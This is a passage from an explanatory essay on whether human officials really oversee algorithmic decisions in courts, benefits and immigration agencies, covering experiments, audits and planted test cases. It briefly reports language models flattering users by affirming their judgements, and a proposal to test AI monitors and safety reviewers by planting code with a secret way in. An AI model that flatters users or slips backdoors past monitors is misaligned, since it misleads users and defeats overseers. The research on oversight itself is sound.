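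An override can also replace one mistake with another. When the AI was wrong, people who had to think first accepted its ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw it immediately. But in 26% of cases they rejected the AI's ingredient and picked a different wrong one. Similarly, a judge who correctly rejects a recommendation for monthly phone calls can still choose the wrong level of supervision.

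In a clearer example, from Green and Chen's experiment, one group learned the true outcome after every estimate. On the first defendant, 43% of their estimates matched the algorithm's prediction. After that, about 26% did. A defendant either misbehaves or doesn't, so a sensible estimate of 30% never looks exactly right, and many participants switched to estimates close to 0% or 100%. This group departed from the algorithm more than any other, so an agency that ranked the designs by override rate would have put this one first, but the group ended up no more accurate about defendants than people who had never seen the algorithm.

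Across all the designs, groups that matched the algorithm more often were more accurate, as one would expect when the algorithm predicts better than the people using it. Where officials have better information than the software uses, a design that increases overrides could improve decisions.

### Showing a score without a recommendation

A court could show judges a score without a recommendation. Albright found evidence that recommendations affect judges separately from scores, which suggests that leaving them out would remove one source of pressure. But even a score alone can change how people weigh risk against other goals, such as a defendant's liberty.

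Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether seeing a software-generated risk score changes how people treat defendants they consider equally risky. The score ranged from 0% to 100%, and the software did not suggest what to do. Some of the 2,140 online workers estimated risk and others made decisions, with or without the score.

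Participants who saw the score gave risk more weight, but did not seem to realise it. Without the score, participants detained about 28% of defendants judged to have a 30% chance of misconduct, and about 70% of those judged to have a 60% chance. With the score, the figures were roughly 22% and 79%. The extra weight on risk reduced detention overall and made decisions somewhat more accurate, but it widened the gap between Black and white defendants' detention rates by an estimated 1.9 percentage points.

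In a second task, participants decided on government loans for home repairs, which are partly meant to help people on low incomes. The score cut the average estimated risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%, but rejections hardly changed, at 22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it. Participants had learned that applicants were safer than they thought, but had also become more cautious.

The researchers used other participants' estimates to infer how risky the decision-makers thought each person was, so the measurement is indirect. Green and Chen describe a consistent result from an experiment in which 340 judges sentenced imaginary defendants. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poorer defendant and less likely to imprison a richer one, although the study could not separate changes in their risk estimates from changes in their priorities.

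More recent evidence from real decisions is more reassuring. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2022 admissions cycle. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 on each application, based on the predicted chance of admission. The researchers built two similarly accurate models and randomly chose which model's score to show.

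The models scored 14,305 applicants differently. The university admitted 4.4% of them when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment rules out an effect much larger than one percentage point. That is a tight limit statistically, but one extra point would raise an applicant's chance of admission from 4% to 5%, a relative increase of 25%.

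The officers were experienced and had essays, recommendation letters and other material to read. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications needed attention. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether officers ignored the score or used it but treated small differences as unimportant. They also did not compare showing a score with showing no score or a recommendation. Their results suggest that a score need not dominate a decision when the official has plenty of other information to consider, unlike a bail judge with a short report and less than five minutes.

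### Showing how uncertain the score is

A risk score expresses uncertainty about what a person will do, but the score itself may also be uncertain, and screens rarely show this. The two admissions models differed only in the years of past applications used to train them, yet they gave different scores to 73% of applicants. An officer who saw a 7 could not tell that an equally good model would have given a 5.

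A screen could show a range, such as 5 to 7, or warn the official when the software is unsure, though such warnings have shown little benefit in studies. In the meals experiment, participants who saw the AI's percentage confidence whenever it was unsure did no better than those who saw only the explanation. The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found that displaying confidence made no significant difference.

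One possible reason is that officials cannot tell from a percentage what to check. A caseworker who reads "70% confident" has to search the whole file for the problem, while one who reads that two databases give different addresses can resolve the discrepancy in a minute. Warnings are easy to add, but officials may assume that a case without one is safe. McLaughlin and Spiess would go further and withhold the recommendation when the software is unsure.

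### Giving explanations

Experiments before 2025 gave little support to the idea that explanations help people notice when software has gone wrong. Green and Chen showed one group which facts had raised or lowered each prediction, and this group did no better than people who saw only the prediction. With explanations, people judging loans relied on the algorithm more when its predictions were better, as they should, but people judging defendants relied on it more when its predictions were worse. The 2024 analysis also found no significant effect from explanations.

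The 2026 update is more favourable to explanations. People's gains over working alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations. But Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory because those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways. Comparing the results with those of people working alone also does not show whether the explanations helped anyone catch errors.

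Whether an explanation helps probably depends on how hard it is to check. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when using the explanation takes less effort than doing the task unaided. The PSA meets this condition for factual errors, because a defence lawyer who sees three points for a pending charge can look up the charge. The Home Office's asylum summaries did not meet it in the trials, because they had no page references.

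Even an explanation that reviewers can check covers only the information the software used. It can help them find a false entry, but it won't show them that the software left out a relevant fact, such as a threat to a witness.

### Sending only some cases to a person

Officials with too many files to check fully could concentrate on the ones most likely to be wrong. The official in the earlier example could fully check 13 of 60 files, and would catch one or two of the six errors by choosing at random. If the software could pick out 13 doubtful files that included four of the errors, the official would catch those four with the same amount of work.

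Reviewers can find it hard to choose which files to check. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a study in Germany, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 students and psychology researchers with grading experience to oversee an AI that marked tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most began by re-marking every answer themselves and later called this inefficient, and one complained that "you still had to read everything".

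The participants then designed screens they would prefer. All four groups sorted or filtered the tests so they could concentrate on the important ones, such as those where the AI was unsure or a student had narrowly failed. Two groups left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each mark, and one of those groups also separated finding errors from fixing them. Faas and colleagues did not test whether the new screens would help people catch more mistakes.

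Removing the accept button makes sense for someone overseeing a system as a whole. In a benefits agency, unselected decisions would then take effect without anyone approving them. Under the UK regulator's draft guidance, those decisions would count as solely automated, and the agency would have to provide the legal safeguards.

Cases could also be selected for review when two models disagree. The two admissions models differed by three or more points for about 21% of applicants, close to the share of files that the official with 60 cases can check fully. But if the record contains a false conviction, two models that both use it may give the same wrong answer. Sorting by the software's confidence has the same weakness, because a false entry that looks normal would not lower the confidence score.

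An agency can also divide the work within each case. Software might add up past convictions while a judge assesses whether a threat was serious. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate tasks in advance, too few to show a clear benefit. In the 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with better results than either the person or the AI achieved alone. This finding is exploratory too, but it fits the Colorado trial, in which a score summarising a family's history let staff concentrate on the new allegation.

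### What online experiments leave out

The participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment and in Green and Chen's did not have a courtroom full of people waiting. A 30-second delay matters little to someone paid to judge meals, but for an official with 60 cases a day it adds up to half an hour, which the official might spend answering email instead of considering the cases. Online workers also earned bonuses for accuracy, whereas a judge may mainly fear blame for a release that goes wrong, and a screen that makes judges think longer might only give them more time to worry about that.

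There are still reasons to take the experiments seriously. Green and Chen point out that judges show many of the same biases as other people, and that online workers in earlier studies used risk scores much as real judges do. The admissions experiment suggests that some professionals are harder to influence. In the 2026 update, online workers benefited less from AI than other participants did, so experiments that rely on them may underestimate how much a good design could help officials.

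Short experiments can also miss how people's behaviour changes as they get used to a tool. Spatola reports that people who got direct answers from AI came to rely on it more over time than people whose AI supported their own reasoning. When the AI later gave bad guidance, those who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. The article does not give the size of the effect, but if it is large, a screen that works well in a short trial could work much worse after a year of daily use.

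## Designing and testing an organisation in which overrides are possible

An official with a well-designed screen may still have seven minutes for each case and a manager who questions every override. An agency that wants officials to use their discretion therefore also has to look at how it assigns, supervises and reviews their work.

### Remedies for particular pressures

An agency can ask officials for the same explanation whether they accept or reject a recommendation. This would remove the shortcut in the Home Office's IPIC tool, where officials must explain a rejection but not an acceptance. The best evidence for this approach is the flight simulation in which volunteers checked automation more carefully when they had to justify their overall performance. Nobody seems to have tested it on caseworkers. By contrast, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania required a written justification and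 a supervisor's approval to override its child welfare tool. Green lists this among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate.

To set caseloads, the agency would time competent staff as they check a sample of files, then assign no more files than fit into the day. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, recommends comparing the time reviewers need with the time they have. If competent reviewers need more time than they have, it recommends letting the system act within fixed limits instead of adding to a queue for approval. Laboratory evidence that busy people miss more errors is strong, but it does not show how many cases a benefits officer can handle. Even long-established limits can lack such evidence. The EU allows airport staff to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although little is known about how their performance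 changes over time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*.

Officials who fear blame need to know how managers will treat an override that turns out badly. Under a good-faith rule, managers would ask what the official knew at the time and whether they had checked the file. Kentucky's bail reform suggests that political cover can change decisions, but there seems to be no test of such a rule. Green would not give officials complete immunity, but would assign them less of the blame if the agency should not have been using the algorithm or could not reasonably have expected them to oversee it. A good-faith rule would also protect bad overrides, since the judges who jailed people for having no telephone number probably meant well. An agency that protects overrides therefore also needs to check whether those overrides are right.

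A reviewer outside the line of command has less reason to defend the agency's targets. At ICE, by contrast, the supervisor who could reverse a release worked for the same agency as the officer who had ordered it. Immigration judges often granted bond to people ICE had detained, though their independence may explain only part of the difference. Independent review is not enough if the reviewer can correct only one case at a time. Australia's tribunal cancelled individual Robodebt debts while the department kept raising others.

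Someone therefore needs the authority to halt the whole system. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar control that brings them to a halt "in a safe state". A benefits agency would have to decide in advance what counts as a safe state. Halting Michigan's MiDAS would have stopped false accusations of fraud, but halting software that pays claims could leave people without money for food. The agency would also have to choose who can give the order, and a manager whose budget depends on the software's savings is a poor choice. No study seems to have compared the alternatives.

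When officials keep overriding the software for the same reason, the agency needs a way to find and correct the fault. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions has done part of this. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports that caseworkers did not see the algorithm's risk scores and received a random mix of high-scoring and low-scoring cases. Their conclusions were therefore a fairly independent check on the scores. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the department also compared referrals from what may be the same model with the results of human review. The model was more likely to refer claimants aged 35 and over, but those referrals were less likely to be correct. The department concluded that the model was performing worse than expected, but it had too little data to check fully for discrimination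 on anything except age.

ICE's revisions mostly brought its tool closer to officers' decisions, which shows the risk of this remedy. An agency should check a sample of overrides against the facts before it changes the software to match them.

### Green's institutional oversight

These remedies assume that the agency should be using the software. Green would first require the agency to show in a written report that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that officials can work with it.

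Green would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate they become. For other uses, whether to adopt an algorithm depends on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, with a higher standard of trust when the stakes are higher. To be trustworthy, an algorithm must have passed rigorous tests for the specific task, and outsiders must be able to examine its code and data.

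| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm deserves little trust** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **Algorithm deserves more trust** | The algorithm mostly or entirely decides | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

Sentencing belongs on the right of this table. Bail in the mid-Atlantic city, where only the risk of misconduct counts, is further left.

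If people will be working with the software, the agency must also test the two together. Green suggests starting with laboratory tests on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, to find out where people go wrong and what helps. The agency would then repeat the tests with practitioners, and adopt the tool only if decisions improved and staff could do the checking expected of them. It would keep monitoring after adoption, for example for racial disparities in overrides, because judges' use of these tools changes over time.

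Green would assume that human oversight does not work until an agency produces this evidence, whereas most organisations assume that it does. EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that agencies and the people affected may wrongly believe that human operators will catch every anomaly.

The agency would then publish its report and seek approval. For local government, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the City Council's permission to use surveillance technology. A department reports on the technology's uses and likely effects, and the council discusses the report at a public meeting before it votes. For state and federal agencies, Green would extend the procedure for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments and justifies its final version in light of them. Under such a rule,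 ICE would probably have had to announce in 2017 that it was deleting the release option. ICE's leaders would also have found it harder to attribute the fall in releases to their officers' discretion.

### Distrust and relationships

In 2023, Johann Laux agreed with Green that agencies should produce evidence, but also asked who would check the people doing the checking. Laux's answer is "institutionalised distrust", an idea from democratic theory. Citizens can reasonably trust a democracy because its elections, courts and divided powers are designed on the assumption that officials may be incompetent or self-interested. Laux would design human oversight on the same assumption, both for officials who can change a decision before it takes effect and for auditors who can only correct it afterwards.

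Laux proposes six principles: justification, fixed terms for auditors, collective decisions, limits on each institution's powers, a right to challenge decisions, and transparency. Some of them conflict. An auditor who depends on a company for repeat work may be too lenient with it. Rotating auditors reduces that temptation, but each new auditor knows less about the system.

Collective decisions have drawbacks too. The AI Act requires two people to verify some biometric identifications separately. Laux thinks that a second person may guard against bad motives, but that two people are almost always too few to improve a judgement by pooling their views. Adding a second searcher has had mixed results in experiments on searching images for rare objects, according to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

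Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, pays more attention to how people work together. Banks argues that officials continue to develop their expertise through their dealings with colleagues, the software's developers and the people their decisions affect. An official who gets a confident answer from software may stop asking colleagues. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than humans did, and users preferred the models that did this. The study supports the concern that models flatter users, but Banks's conclusion that officials will become isolated is still a prediction.

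Child protection staff in Douglas County, Colorado, dismissed scores partly because they thought the model used parents' criminal records, a misunderstanding that regular meetings with developers would probably have cleared up. But Laux's distrust and Banks's cooperation can be hard to combine, because a reviewer who works closely with developers learns more about the system but may also become reluctant to criticise it. An agency could encourage its caseworkers to work with developers and keep its auditors at a distance.

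### Cost, delay and capture

Designing and testing for effective oversight costs money. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check whether oversight is effective. An auditor with a checklist can quickly confirm that staff have had training and that a stop button exists, but not that anyone notices errors. An experiment can measure whether they do, but it requires specialists, its results may not apply in another office, and the agency may have to repeat it when the software or staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with experiments where a checklist leaves doubt. Agencies that use the same tool could also share the cost of a test.

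Delay can also do harm. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that American states are increasingly adopting AI to reduce caseloads, while advocates see little evidence of safeguards. A state with a long queue of claimants will not welcome another year of tests, and a long approval process can hold back a tool that helps. It would have postponed the fall in children's hospital visits that followed one Colorado county's use of a risk score. That result came from a randomised trial, so once smaller tests have ruled out obvious dangers, an agency can sometimes help people while it collects evidence.

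Capture is harder to prevent, because the agency writes its own justification and benefits from choosing an easy test. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any oversight could count as compliant, and an organisation could defend whatever it had done as the best option available. Public approval doesn't fully solve this. The people most affected by benefits and immigration software often have little political influence, and many voters might have supported ICE's deletion of the release option. Courts would still have to protect people the majority is willing to treat unfairly.

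### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Two reviewers, A and B, each go through all 1,000 and override 50. Every override of a wrong recommendation produces the right answer.

| | No review | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Errors caught | 0 | 40 | 5 |
| Right answers spoiled | 0 | 10 | 45 |
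| Errors left | 100 | 70 | 140 |

Both reviewers override 5% of recommendations, but A removes 30 errors overall, while B adds 40. B overrides 5% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones, which is what we would expect if B picked files at random.

To tell them apart, the agency has to know which recommendations were wrong. In ordinary work it usually doesn't, and in bail it may never find out because of the selective labels problem. It can get around this by planting cases whose correct answers it already knows.

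### Planted test cases

Airports have tested screeners this way for decades. Software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it. The screener gets immediate feedback and then looks at the real bag again. In the EU, screeners who score too low must have more training.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The images appeared in 2.9% of bags. Screeners who found more of them also did better in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. The planted images were therefore a useful measure of screeners' performance, although many did not look real.

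The number of test cases an agency needs depends on what it wants to know. If an official's true error-catching rate is 40%, the rate measured from n planted errors will fall within this margin of it about 95% of the time:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ n)

The margin of error is about 19 percentage points with 25 planted errors, about 10 with 100, and about 5 with 400. Twenty-five would usually be enough to distinguish A, who would catch about ten of them, from B, who would catch about one, but not to distinguish A from a colleague who catches half.

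Comparing individuals fairly takes more cases. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. That is adequate for a first indication. Where a score has consequences for someone, such as compulsory retraining, they advise at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. The standard formula for a test that is k times as long is

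new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the original reliability. Starting from 0.7 with 100 images, a reliability of 0.8 takes about 170 images and 0.9 takes about 390.

If an official handles 60 cases a day and 2.9% of them contain planted errors, the official would see fewer than two planted errors a day and would take about 11 weeks to reach 100. Checking all 100 fully, at 25 minutes each, would take nearly 42 hours that could have been spent on real claims. An agency that only wants to measure an office's overall performance needs far fewer planted errors per official. Twenty officials with 20 planted errors each would provide 400 results, enough to estimate the office's average but not to rank its staff.

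Testing only with planted errors can also reward the wrong behaviour, because an official who rejected every recommendation would catch them all. The agency therefore needs to include cases where it knows the recommendation is right. Some airport systems insert complete images of harmless bags for this purpose. Wrong overrides are rarer than missed errors, so measuring them takes more cases. Among 100 correct recommendations, A would wrongly override about one and B about five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

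The tests must look like real work. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and found something wrong with 34% of them. In one example, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in a tray but 8% of images of a bag. Officials who learn to recognise tests may check those files and hurry through the rest. A benefits agency could avoid this by reusing closed files in which an appeal found a mistake, with the names and dates changed. It would also have to stop any decision on a planted file from taking effect.

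The kind of error an organisation plants matters too. Becker and colleagues had students search for rare letters on a screen and mixed in extra trials that always contained one. The students then found more of the rare letters in the ordinary trials, so planted cases can improve performance as well as measure it. But they improved mainly at finding letters like the planted ones. If a benefits agency plants only arithmetic mistakes, its staff may get better at catching those and still not notice when a summary leaves out a police visit.

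### What time logs, comparisons and appeals can add

Agencies already hold other records that can help show whether people are really reviewing decisions. These records cost less to use than planted cases, but none of them measures the share of errors that reviewers catch.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each case | Decisions too quick for anyone to have read the file | Whether the official was paying attention |
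| Differences between officials with similar cases | Results that depend on who decides | Mistakes that every official makes |
| Reversals on appeal | Faults that people discover and can prove | Mistakes nobody appeals, including unduly generous decisions |

Time logs are most useful for identifying extreme cases. The average of 1.2 seconds per case that ProPublica reported at Cigna is too short for a proper review, but 20 minutes might mean careful reading or a long telephone call about something else. If managers set a minimum time, staff can leave the file open while they do other work.

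Comparisons between officials are fair only if cases are assigned at random, as they were under the court rota in the mid-Atlantic city. Even then, a small difference between officials isn't necessarily good, because officials who all accept every machine recommendation will agree perfectly. Appeals are more useful for finding the cause of a mistake than for counting mistakes.

An agency can also have experienced staff decide a random sample of cases again, without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. The sample includes people who never appeal. American unemployment agencies already have part of what this requires, because federal and state teams audit a random selection of eligibility decisions every quarter.

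### When there is no correct answer

Two careful judges can give different sentences without either being wrong, so nobody can plant a "wrong" sentence recommendation the way an airport plants a gun to test its screeners. A court could plant a false conviction or a misquoted law in a case file, but this would test only whether the judge checks facts and law. A judge could pass and still give a risk score far too much weight.

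The other measures are also less informative here. A time log can still show that a judge could not have read the background report, but not how well the judge reasoned. Differences between judges might reflect arbitrariness or reasonable disagreement about mercy. Appeal courts generally review whether a sentence was lawful, not whether it was the best one, so few reversals would be weak evidence that judges had used their discretion well. Langer and colleagues see the same difficulty with fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. Laux warns that written justifications can make such questions look more settled than they are.

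A court can still test whether its judges' sentences respond to the right facts. It could give judges pairs of imaginary files that differ in one fact. The sentences should usually differ if only one defendant acted under threat, even when the software makes the same recommendation for both, but they should not differ if the only difference is the defendant's race. The court could also change only the recommendation, to measure how much it affects the sentence. The experiment in which 340 judges sentenced imaginary defendants, with or without a risk assessment, shows that judges will take part in this kind of research. However, they may decide real cases differently, because they know the files are imaginary and that nobody will blame them for the result.

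### Who has published a test

No court, immigration authority or benefits agency appears to have published a test that plants mistakes to measure how many its officials catch. AI companies have not published one for their safety reviewers either, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). The paper reports that less than 0.01% of AI agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety review. It proposes planting flaws, such as a code change that opens a secret way in, and publishing the share that both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss.

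A software fault at one child welfare agency accidentally tested whether workers could overrule a machine. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied the agency's workers, who decided which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The software had been miscalculating some risk scores because it processed families' histories incorrectly, but the workers could look up the correct histories in another part of the system. They considered the scores without following them blindly, and their freedom to disagree reduced the harm from the faulty ones. Workers who had only the scores might have done much worse.

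The most thorough published test from a benefits agency instead measured how long decisions took, how staff edited a language model's questions and how good the results were. Colorado's labour department worked with researchers at Stanford on the model, which suggests follow-up questions when a worker and a former employer disagree about why a job ended. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial on real past claims that compared questions from the model alone, from staff using the model and from staff working unaided. The department's quality team scored the results.

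In the trial, staff who used the system did no better and worked no faster than colleagues who had no AI, although the model may have made their work more consistent. The staff liked the system, and its questions were much better than those in the department's old files. Many agencies would have bought it on that evidence. But the unaided staff also did better than the old files would suggest, perhaps because people take more care when they know that someone will score their work.
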